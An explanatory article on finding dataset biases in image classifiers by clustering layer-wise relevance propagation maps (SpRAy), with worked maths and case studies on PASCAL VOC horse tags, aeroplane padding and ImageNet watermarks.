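# Finding dataset biases by clustering model explanations, and measuring how much they shift predictions

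## Dataset bias and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program that uses the pixels of a picture to assign it to a category, such as "horse" or "malignant lesion". Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its weights on thousands of labelled pictures until its predictions mostly match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which features of a picture the network should use. If the pictures in one category happen to carry a mark that the others lack, the network can learn to recognise the mark instead of the object. One classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, and black frames around pictures of skin lesions shifted another classifier's predictions from "benign" to "malignant".

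Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, define bias in data as any departure from the truth in collecting data that can lead to false conclusions. Such bias is hard to find because image collections are too large for anyone to look through, and the usual measure of quality, accuracy on test images, often doesn't reveal it. Researchers therefore sort a model's explanations into groups for a person to inspect. To test a mark suspected of causing bias, they insert it into images and measure how much the predictions change.

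### Scores, thresholds and shortcuts

A classifier outputs a number, which is compared with a threshold to give the category. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use the convention that a score f(x) above zero means the picture x contains the thing being detected, a score below zero means it does not, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. Subtracting 0.5 from a probability gives a score that fits this convention. With many categories, the network typically computes one score for each, and the highest score determines the category. A small disturbance can change the category only when the score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.80 leaves the answer unchanged, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses it.

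An artifact is a visible element that does not belong to the object, such as a ruler, a frame or a watermark. When an artifact appears more often in one class than in another, the dataset contains a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a class that holds in the dataset but not in the task itself. Spurious correlations can also occur without artifacts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so even a careful collection of photographs will link the background to the label. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, that link comes from how people collected them. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would want the model to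 use the water.

A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Training allows this because a label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. Networks also tend to learn whatever is easiest to fit, and a crisp watermark in a fixed corner is easier to fit than the shape of an animal seen from any angle. The survey adds that a shortcut can predict the labels in a dataset better than the real evidence does, if that evidence is noisier.

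Developers normally check what a model has learned by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. This test often misses dataset bias because the held-out images come from the same collection, and the artifact is as common in the same classes. The shortcut may then stay hidden until the model is deployed on images where the artifact no longer correlates with the class (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 2026).

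*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) arranged breast MRI scans so that, in both the training and validation data, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5 tesla magnetic field and every slice without one came from a 3 tesla scanner. The validation slices came from different patients than the training slices. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 0.99 on validation but 0.52, about chance level, on test patients without the planted link. Ten repetitions with different random patients gave similar results. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye.

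This failure is commonly called the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the reactions of the people around him. When Hans could not see the questioner's face, he could not answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applies the name to models that get the right answer from a clue that may be missing in the real world.

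### Correlation, use and harm

Three claims about an artifact each need their own evidence: that it is correlated with a class, that the model uses it, and that using it does harm. Evidence of the correlation is not enough to establish the other two.

Correlation between an attribute and a label is a property of the data, not of any model, and anyone with labels can establish it by counting. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) writes the condition as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), which means that knowing a picture or text has attribute *a* changes the probability that its label is *y*.

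Whether a feature that correlates with a label affects predictions depends on the trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava studied text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten surface features, such as negation words, that correlated with a label. They then edited each feature out of example sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for that label fell. Of the ten features, the language model BERT used nine and its relative RoBERTa used six. One feature raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it.

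In the MRI experiment, Won and colleagues also built a split in which the type of surgery planned for the patient correlated perfectly with the tumour label. A network that could read surgery type off the scans would have scored close to 1 in validation. Their two networks scored 0.70 and 0.75 in validation and 0.74 and 0.77 on the unbiased test set, not far below the 0.77 and 0.81 of networks trained on the same number of patients with no planted link. The correlation was as strong as the one with field strength, but the networks mostly did not rely on it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that even models with the same architecture differed substantially in how much they relied on clues outside the object, depending on how their developers had trained them.

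Whether relying on a spurious feature harms a model's predictions depends on where the model is deployed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. A model that relies on such a feature adds noise to its predictions once deployed. If the feature's link to the target persisted in deployment, relying on it would still help.

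Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a more concrete test. They call a feature harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the class with no object of that class present. Bird feeders often appear in training pictures of hummingbirds, and using the feeder as supporting evidence is no great sin, since people use context too. But the classifiers they examined labelled pictures of an empty feeder "hummingbird", and did the same with bees on a feeder. (Their vocabulary differs slightly from the survey's: they call a feature spurious only once the classifier has picked it up.)

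Studies disagree somewhat about when spurious features do harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that they hurt only when they are easier to learn than the features that matter. The 2024 survey reports that models can favour shortcuts that are not inherently easier. Ease of learning therefore seems to be a good warning sign, but spurious features that are not easier to learn may still do harm.

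### Local and global explanations

Researchers often start from explanations of a model's predictions to find out what information the model uses. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. The most common local explanation for images is the attribution map, also called a heat map or relevance map, which gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Positive scores mark evidence for the class, and negative scores mark evidence against it.

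There are several ways to get such scores. Kang and colleagues delete one small patch of the image at a time and record how far the model's confidence drops. Older sensitivity methods compute which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this describes how the score varies locally, not the score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach and colleagues, instead divides up the score the network gave.

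### How LRP works

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron *j* receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron *i* below it, where xᵢ is the lower neuron's output and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The neuron adds these contributions and a constant bⱼ to get zⱼ. The constant is called a bias term, which is unrelated to dataset bias. The neuron then applies a simple function to zⱼ, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

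LRP runs after this forward pass and goes the other way. It begins at the output, whose relevance is the score f(x) itself. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A lower neuron may feed several neurons above it, so its own relevance is the sum of what comes back from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The procedure repeats these two steps, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. For a colour image, each pixel's score is the sum of its red, green and blue channel scores.

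Suppose a toy network has three input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output, with no bias terms. Pixel A is on the animal and has value 2, pixel B is in the background and has value 1, and pixel C is on a tag in the corner and has value 3. The weights into hidden neuron 1 are 1, −1 and 1, so it receives 2, −1 and 3, totaling 4. The weights into hidden neuron 2 are 1, 2 and 0, so it receives 2, 2 and 0, also totaling 4. The output neuron weights these totals by 2 and −0.5, giving a score of 8 − 2 = 6, well above a threshold of zero.

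In the backward pass, hidden neuron 1 gets a relevance of 8 and hidden neuron 2 gets −2. Neuron 1 splits its relevance in the proportions 2/4, −1/4 and 3/4. Neuron 2 splits its relevance in the proportions 2/4, 2/4 and 0.

| Pixel | From hidden neuron 1 | From hidden neuron 2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (animal) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| C (corner tag) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | −2 | 6 |

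The pixel scores add up to 6, the network's output. This is the conservation property, f(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since the relevance flowing into a neuron equals the relevance flowing out. In the example, the tag received twice as much relevance as the animal, a pattern an auditor would want to know about.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that conservation is exact only without bias terms. If hidden neuron 1 had a bias term of 1, its total would be 5 and its relevance 10. The pixels would receive 8 of that, and the bias term would absorb the other 2. The basic rule also produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 total 0.1, so their shares are 50 and −49. A common remedy is to move the denominator away from zero by a small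 constant ε, which absorbs a little more relevance. Practitioners usually use different rules near the output, in the middle layers and near the pixels.

A map can satisfy conservation and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the pixel contributions in the toy network, this rule would yield 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which also sum to 6 but make the background look like evidence for the animal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

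A pixel's relevance also doesn't always match the effect of changing the pixel. In the toy network, setting the tag to zero lowers the score by exactly the tag's relevance, from 6 to 0. Setting both the tag and the animal to zero should lower it by 9, to −3, but it falls only to −1, because the first hidden neuron's total drops below zero and the network replaces it with zero. Such effects are very common in networks with millions of neurons, so the changes a map suggests still need to be tested.

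### Too many maps to read

Someone who suspects a shortcut could read explanation maps one by one, but Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also point out that a handful of sensible maps cannot show that a model is free of shortcuts, because not every image contains the artifact. If the artifact appears in 1% of a class, a random sample of 50 maps will miss it about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes roughly 300 maps. These figures are for one class, and the reader must then recognise a single odd map as part of a pattern.

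In semi-automated methods, software computes explanation maps for a whole set of images and groups similar ones, so that a recurring pattern in the model's behavior appears as a group rather than an isolated case. A person then decides what the maps in each group have in common. This turns many local explanations into a rough global one. The human step is hard to remove because the maps contain no information about the purpose of the task. A group of maps that highlight water could reveal a shortcut if the task is to sort birds by species, or a sound strategy if it is to sort them by habitat.

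The inspection produces a candidate bias, which is a feature that screening has flagged but no test has yet confirmed. Mikołajczyk and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. If the model seems to associate dogs with bars, they suggest adding bars to every picture and measuring how much the scores change on average. An auditor of any classifier therefore needs to find out which image features are suspect and how much each one shifts the predictions.

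## Horse photographs with a source tag: clustering attribution maps

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years as a standard test of image recognition. It has labels for 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and sofas. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a small copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag went unnoticed until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined attribution maps by hand in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

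Lapuschkin and colleagues, largely the same group, returned to these photographs in 2019 with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the attribution maps of a whole class. They already knew about the tag, so the horse photographs tested whether clustering would recover a known shortcut. They then found a shortcut they had not known about in the aeroplane photographs.

### Similar scores from different evidence

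Both papers compare a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network classifier. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, measures small patterns of light and dark all over a picture and summarises how they differ from 256 typical patterns. It makes one summary for the whole picture and seven more for parts of it (three strips and four quarters), which roughly records where each pattern occurred. Twenty detectors, one per class, turn these summaries into scores. The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then trained further on PASCAL VOC photographs.

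The table gives their average precision, which measures how well a detector's scores rank photographs that contain the object above those that do not.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

For horses, the two figures differ by about one point. Anyone using these numbers to look for problems would start with sheep. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this kind of comparison, it singled out birds, dogs and sheep, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes, the three classes in which they found suspicious strategies.

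In the attribution maps for one horse photograph, the network's relevance fell on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell on the tag in the bottom-left corner. Bach and colleagues found the same concentration when they averaged the maps over a sample of horse photographs, so the pattern was not limited to one image.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the Fisher vector classifier divides the picture. Each quarter has its own features, so the horse detector can heavily weight a pattern that occurs only in the bottom-left quarter. PASCAL VOC is also small, whereas the network had already learned filters for animals from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. The tag cannot explain all of the Fisher vector classifier's score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of those photographs are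 of jumping competitions, where the hurdles served as another clue.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car

To check what the maps suggested, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier then no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner of its map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's score and map hardly changed.

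They also made the opposite edit, adding the tag to a composite picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the original picture, but detected one after the tag was added. The main text of the paper describes this as a change from "car" to "horse", but each class has its own detector, and the example in the appendix shows only the horse detector switching from no to yes.

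Removing the tag from one horse photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a car in a meadow made it detect a horse. These results come from individual pictures, so they don't show how many horse photographs the classifier would miss without the tag. A meadow is also a typical background for a horse. It didn't trigger the detector on its own, but the same tag might have had less effect on a car in a city street.

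Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the network did about equally well on both groups. Such comparisons can mislead because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but the network's maps showed no relevance on the hurdles. Those photographs tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network's relevance fell on the horse and the rider's knees. Changing only the tag in a single photograph avoids this problem.

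### How SpRAy groups the maps

Someone had to suspect the tag before making the edits. SpRAy is meant to suggest what to suspect. It analyzes one classifier and one class at a time, and first computes an LRP map for every photograph in the class.

The next step shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell, leaving 400 numbers per map. This speeds up the later steps and makes maps of different shapes comparable, which matters because the Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 grids gave the same qualitative results.

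The software then builds a similarity graph, a network of points and links in which each point is a map. It links every map to its *k* nearest neighbours, meaning the maps whose 400 numbers differ least from its own. The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of maps, so a class with 300 photographs would have a *k* of about 6 (using the natural logarithm). In symbols:

wᵢⱼ = 1 if map *i* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of map *j*, or *j* among those of *i*; otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0

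The number of links a map has is its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. With the links in a matrix W and the degrees along the diagonal of a matrix D, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

SpRAy uses a normalized version, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes:

L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

For a graph without self-links, this matrix has 1 in every diagonal position and −wᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) everywhere else.

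The Laplacian is useful because it measures how badly a proposed grouping cuts across the links. Suppose each map *i* receives a number fᵢ. As von Luxburg shows in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), L gives this list of numbers the value

½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The value is zero when linked maps have equal numbers and grows as their numbers differ more. (The normalized version first divides each fᵢ by √dᵢ.) If the graph consists of two separate pieces, every map in one piece can have the number 1 and every map in the other 0, and the value is still zero.

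The software finds the lists with the lowest penalty by computing the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a low penalty. The number of eigenvalues equal to exactly zero is the number of completely separate pieces in the graph.

Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero instead of exactly zero. The user sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. If the jump comes after the fourth eigenvalue, the maps probably form four clusters. The software then takes the four corresponding eigenvectors and represents each map by its entries in them, which replaces the map's 400 numbers with four. A clustering method such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several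 centres, then sorts the maps into groups.

Finally, the user looks at the maps and photographs in each cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the maps in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, but they treat this plot as an optional aid.

### A worked example with six maps

Suppose a class has only six maps. Maps 1, 2 and 3 have their relevance in the bottom-left corner, and maps 4, 5 and 6 have theirs in the centre. Every map is linked to the two others in its group with a weight of 1, and there are no other links. Each map therefore has degree 2, and the normalized Laplacian for either group is:

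| | First map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Second map | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Third map | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 1, 1) gives 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 in each position, so one eigenvalue is 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (1.5, −1.5, 0), which is the same list scaled by 1.5, and (1, 1, −2) is scaled by 1.5 too. Each group therefore has the eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the six maps together have 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters.

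The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 can be written as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Each map's coordinates are its entries in these two vectors. Maps 1 to 3 therefore all become the point (1, 0) and maps 4 to 6 all become (0, 1), so any clustering method could separate the two groups.

Now suppose map 3 is also linked to map 4, perhaps because both have some relevance halfway between the corner and the centre. The eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The graph is now a single piece, so only one eigenvalue is zero. The largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, but it has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.96.

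The gap between eigenvalues disappears when there are enough links between groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted an example from von Luxburg in which points come from four bell curves whose centres lie two units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were zero and the gap was obvious. At 0.4 the gap still indicated four groups, and at 0.8 there was no clear gap. Von Luxburg also warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built, and that there is no well-founded rule for choosing settings such as *k*. The stable results across grid sizes are reassuring, but they don't show whether a different *k* would have produced the same clusters.

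### Four clusters of horse maps

When the researchers applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, they saw gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. They describe four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in portrait-format photographs
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting the source tag in landscape-format photographs

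SpRAy recovered the known shortcut, but it split one artifact into two clusters. This probably happened because the shrinking step puts tall and wide photographs on the same square grid, so a tag of the same size covers a different pattern of cells in each.

The eigenvalues for the network's horse maps had their largest gap after the first, which indicates a single connected group. The researchers found the same pattern when they clustered the photographs directly. The photographs grouped by scene and colour, and the tag occupies very few pixels. The tag clusters emerged only from the maps, where a small area can hold most of the relevance.

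The researchers then ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, since a low value suggests that a class splits into distinct groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had the lowest value and boats the second lowest, followed by a noticeable rise to cars in third place. The boat maps showed relevance on the water below the boats, while the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class. For a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted "aeroplane" and not "boat".

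### Aeroplanes and padded borders

For the neural network, the aeroplane class ranked only third by the second eigenvalue, but its eigenvalues rose unusually fast, with large gaps between several of the smallest. On the t-SNE plot, the researchers noticed a small cluster of attribution maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

The researchers added those edges when they made the photographs square, because the network accepts only square inputs. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's border. They then cropped the result to its central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph would get 32 rows of padding at the top and 32 at the bottom, and about 17 rows of each would remain after the crop. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, the padding is usually a plain blue band.

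The researchers had previously inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand and missed this pattern. A summary measure had not revealed it either. Bach and colleagues compared the relevance outside an object with the relevance inside it, and aeroplanes were among the classes for which the network used the least context. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, so the average did not reveal the group of photographs in which the border also mattered.

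To test the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in five other ways:

- extending them with a mirror image of their own content
- cropping them to a central square
- padding them with sky blue taken from a test photograph
- padding them with one random colour
- padding them with random noise

They compared the network's average aeroplane score under each method with its score under the original padding. On aeroplane photographs, all five alternatives lowered the average, and random noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, and much less than a single random colour. In two examples, sky blue raised the score slightly even though it did not match the photograph's background. Noise also removed the relevance from the borders of the maps but left the relevance in the centre almost unchanged.

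The drop with noise is not conclusive on its own, because noise looks unlike anything in the training photographs and might disturb the network for other reasons. Cropping is also inconclusive, because it enlarges the object as well as removing the border. The second experiment, on photographs without aeroplanes, is more persuasive. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score there too, but padding with a suitable plain colour raised it. General disturbance would not easily explain why adding a blue band raises the aeroplane score for photographs of other objects.

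They also divided these photographs by format. About 3,800 were landscape and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were portrait and needed it at the sides. On average, plain padding at the sides raised the aeroplane score less than plain padding at the top and bottom. This fits the maps, where the left and right edges had little relevance.

The experiments provide good evidence that the padding influenced the network's scores. However, they measured average changes in score, which don't show how many photographs switched class. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might raise many false alarms if someone used it with a camera pointed at the sky. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

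### How much of the work was automatic

Once someone has chosen the settings, SpRAy clusters the attribution maps automatically, but it only gives each map a label such as "cluster 3". A person had to open that cluster, compare the maps with the photographs, and recognise a source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the horse strategies "without any human interaction", which is accurate only for the clustering step. The same paper calls the method "semi-automated", and its description of the steps ends with the user inspecting the clusters.

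People also chose the classifier, the LRP rules, the grid size, the number of neighbours and the type of Laplacian before the clustering began. Afterwards they interpreted the eigenvalues, which for the horse maps had two gaps and so suggested two possible numbers of clusters. They decided to look more closely at aeroplanes, although that class ranked third. They recognised that two of the horse clusters involved the same tag, and judged that relying on a tag was a fault while relying on a horse and rider was not. They also came up with the padding experiments.

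*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that the original procedure involves "a considerable amount of manual analyses", including reading the number of clusters off the eigenvalues. Delzer and Bender add that identifying the strategies takes sufficient knowledge of the subject. They also point out that the 2019 paper gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other methods, and suggest that one reason may have been its ability to handle irregularly shaped clusters.

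SpRAy nevertheless saved a great deal of work by reducing the maps for each class to a few groups. It also led the researchers to a pattern they had missed when reading maps themselves. The study cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knew how many shortcuts the two classifiers had learned.

### Where relevance falls, and what lies beneath it

After the shrinking step, a map records only how much relevance fell in each part of the picture. Two maps are similar if their relevance has a similar position, shape and strength. Comparing maps this way suits a tag that stays near one corner or padding that always lies along the edges.

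An artifact is harder to find when its position varies between images. If a watermark appeared in a different place in every photograph, the maps would have no common pattern, and the clustering might scatter them among other groups. The two clusters for the horse tag are a mild case of this problem. Summing relevance within each cell can also hide a small feature, because positive and negative scores in the same cell cancel out.

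The grid contains no information about the colours or objects in the photograph. Relevance in the bottom-left corner looks the same whether it lies on a copyright tag, a patch of grass or a horse's hoof. Two different features in the same place can therefore end up in one cluster, and a reader has to look at the photographs to tell them apart. Later methods address this by clustering the maps together with the images they explain.

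The eigengap would also miss a shortcut that a classifier used in the same way on every photograph in a class, because the maps would form one dense cluster with no gap. A gap indicates that the classifier treats some photographs differently from others, but not whether it treats any of them wrongly. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a related case in the aeroplane maps of the Fisher vector classifier, which relied on plain background in the upper part of the picture. They could see this pattern by looking closely at the t-SNE plot, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

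## Screening the classes of ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for someone to examine the eigenvalues of each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs, so nobody can inspect every cluster, and researchers need a screening method to choose where to look first. One approach ranks the classes by how cleanly their attribution maps split into groups. Another ranks the network's internal features within each class, and people inspect only the top few.

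### Ranking classes by how cleanly their maps split

Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, ranked the classes for VGG-16, a widely used network already trained on ImageNet. (They later expanded the paper and renamed it *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.) They computed an LRP map for every training photograph and grouped each class's maps using SpRAy with a few changes. VGG-16 accepts only one image size, so they skipped the shrinking step and compared all 224 × 224 values. They also linked each map to its 10 nearest neighbours, instead of the 8 that the earlier logarithm rule would have given for a class of 1,300 photographs, because fewer than 10 broke the graph into too many pieces and more than 10 made little difference.

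They also tried to make SpRAy less dependent on position by replacing the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between maps with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This measure compares how far apart the important points are within each map, which doesn't change when a shape moves, rotates or flips. With it, SpRAy grouped photographs of great grey owls by the relevance on their faces, wherever the faces were in the image. But they found these clusters much harder to interpret and went back to the Euclidean distance. Their ImageNet results are therefore biased towards artifacts that appear in the same position across images.

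A separability score called τ (tau) replaces the search for an eigengap. It uses Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the direction along which groups differ most relative to the spread inside them. After SpRAy has given each map *i* its new coordinates xᵢ, k-means divides the maps into *K* clusters. With μₖ as the mean of cluster *k* and μ as the mean of all maps, the scatter within and between clusters is

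S_w = Σₖ Σ_(i in cluster k) (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

The software finds the direction *v* with the largest ratio of the two. It repeats this for every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and takes the average:

τ = (1/29) Σ_(K=2…30) max over v of (vᵀ S_b v) / (vᵀ S_w v)

Suppose three maps have the coordinates 0, 1 and 2 along some direction, and three others have 9, 10 and 11. The cluster means are 1 and 10 and the overall mean is 5.5, so the scatter between clusters is 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5. The scatter within them is 4, which gives a ratio of about 10. If the second cluster were at 3, 4 and 5, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

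Averaging over 29 clusterings removes the need to choose the number of clusters. S_b has one term per cluster, whatever the cluster's size, so a small group of unusual maps can raise the score. This is useful because an artifact may occur in only a few dozen photographs.

| Highest-scoring classes | τ | Lowest-scoring classes | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Sliding door | 0.41 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Bannister | 0.42 |
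| Book jacket | 1.14 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
| Bottle cap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Wallet | 0.43 |
| Clumber (a spaniel) | 1.12 | Home theater | 0.44 |
| Stole | 1.06 | Fountain | 0.44 |

The laptop class scores nearly four times as high as the next one. It contains a set of nearly identical computer-rendered pictures, each with a laptop in exactly the same pose. Their maps are also nearly identical, so they form a very tight cluster. The high score reflects these near-duplicates and doesn't by itself establish a bias, since the relevance in the maps follows the outline of the laptop's lid, which is part of the object.

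Anders and colleagues nevertheless treat the lid as a shortcut in the expanded paper. They could be right if the network has memorised one outline and recognises other laptops less well, but the score can't show whether it has.

### Artifacts in the clusters

Anders and colleagues found artifacts in several classes by inspecting clusters:

- **Stole:** digitally rounded white corners, apparently from one photographer, and a wooden mannequin head that often appears with the garment
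- **Garbage truck:** a yellow watermark in the bottom-left corner
- **Stethoscope:** padding at the top and bottom that was already part of the images
- **Jigsaw puzzle:** at least three patterns of puzzle cuts that someone had pasted digitally over ordinary pictures
- **Mountain bike:** a grey border
- **Carton:** faint Chinese characters across the middle and a small orange watermark at the bottom right

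Only stethoscope and stole are among the seven highest-scoring classes, so a reader who stopped there would have missed the rest.

To test some of these candidate biases, the researchers inserted each artifact into photographs from other classes. They used 2,000 photographs per artifact, except for the mannequin head, which they placed in 10. They recorded how many places the artifact's class rose among the network's 1,000 ranked answers and how much its probability changed. They also painted over the artifacts in the affected validation photographs, which numbered 10 to 44 per artifact.

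| Artifact | Places gained after insertion | Change in probability after insertion | Change in probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole: rounded corners | 58 | +0.0004 | −0.18 |
| Stole: mannequin head | 106 | +0.008 | −0.37 |
| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 1 | 221 | +0.016 | −0.01 |
| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 2 | 356 | +0.84 | −0.92 |
| Jigsaw puzzle: pattern 3 | 356 | +0.95 | −0.93 |
| Mountain bike: grey border | −101 | +0.0001 | +0.02 |

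A class can rise many places in the ranking without coming close to being the top prediction. Rounded corners moved "stole" up 58 places on average but added only 0.0004 to its probability. Adding the mannequin head to other pictures had little effect on the probability of "stole", but removing it from pictures of stoles lowered that probability by 0.37, though the class fell by less than one place on average. The network seems to use the head as supporting evidence when a stole is present, but the head alone rarely seems to be enough. The grey border made "mountain bike" less likely relative to other classes, possibly because pictures in classes such as espresso maker and guillotine have similar borders.

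The jigsaw patterns had by far the largest effects, but they are the hardest to interpret. A photograph of ladybirds with puzzle cuts drawn over it looks like a jigsaw puzzle, and a person might label it as one. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is the only feature that defines the class in many of these photographs. Whether the pattern counts as an artifact depends on what the label means.

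The garbage-truck watermark is a clearer artifact, but it had a smaller effect. The researchers trained two copies of the network further on five classes, one with the original photographs and one with the watermark on every photograph, so that it no longer indicated a class. When they added the watermark to all 250 validation photographs, the first copy's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.4%, a difference of four or five photographs. The second copy's accuracy stayed at 99.8%. In a later experiment with 100 classes, the watermark again barely lowered accuracy, which the researchers called "somewhat surprising". The attribution maps showed strong relevance on the watermark, but this was a poor guide to how many predictions would change.

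Some of these artifacts also occur in ImageNet's validation photographs, where they can inflate accuracy. In the examples that Anders and colleagues examined, the explanations for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, like those for VGG-16, assigned relevance to the carton and garbage-truck watermarks, the puzzle patterns and both stole artifacts.

### A shortcut that the screen missed

As with PASCAL VOC, we can't tell from the ImageNet results how many shortcuts SpRAy missed. Anders and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They coloured about a fifth of the training images of one digit and trained simple networks on the altered collection. All of them scored about 99% on test images with the same pattern of colouring.

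The researchers then coloured every test image. Some networks lost little accuracy, while others fell to about 10%, roughly what a network would score if it labelled every image as the coloured digit.

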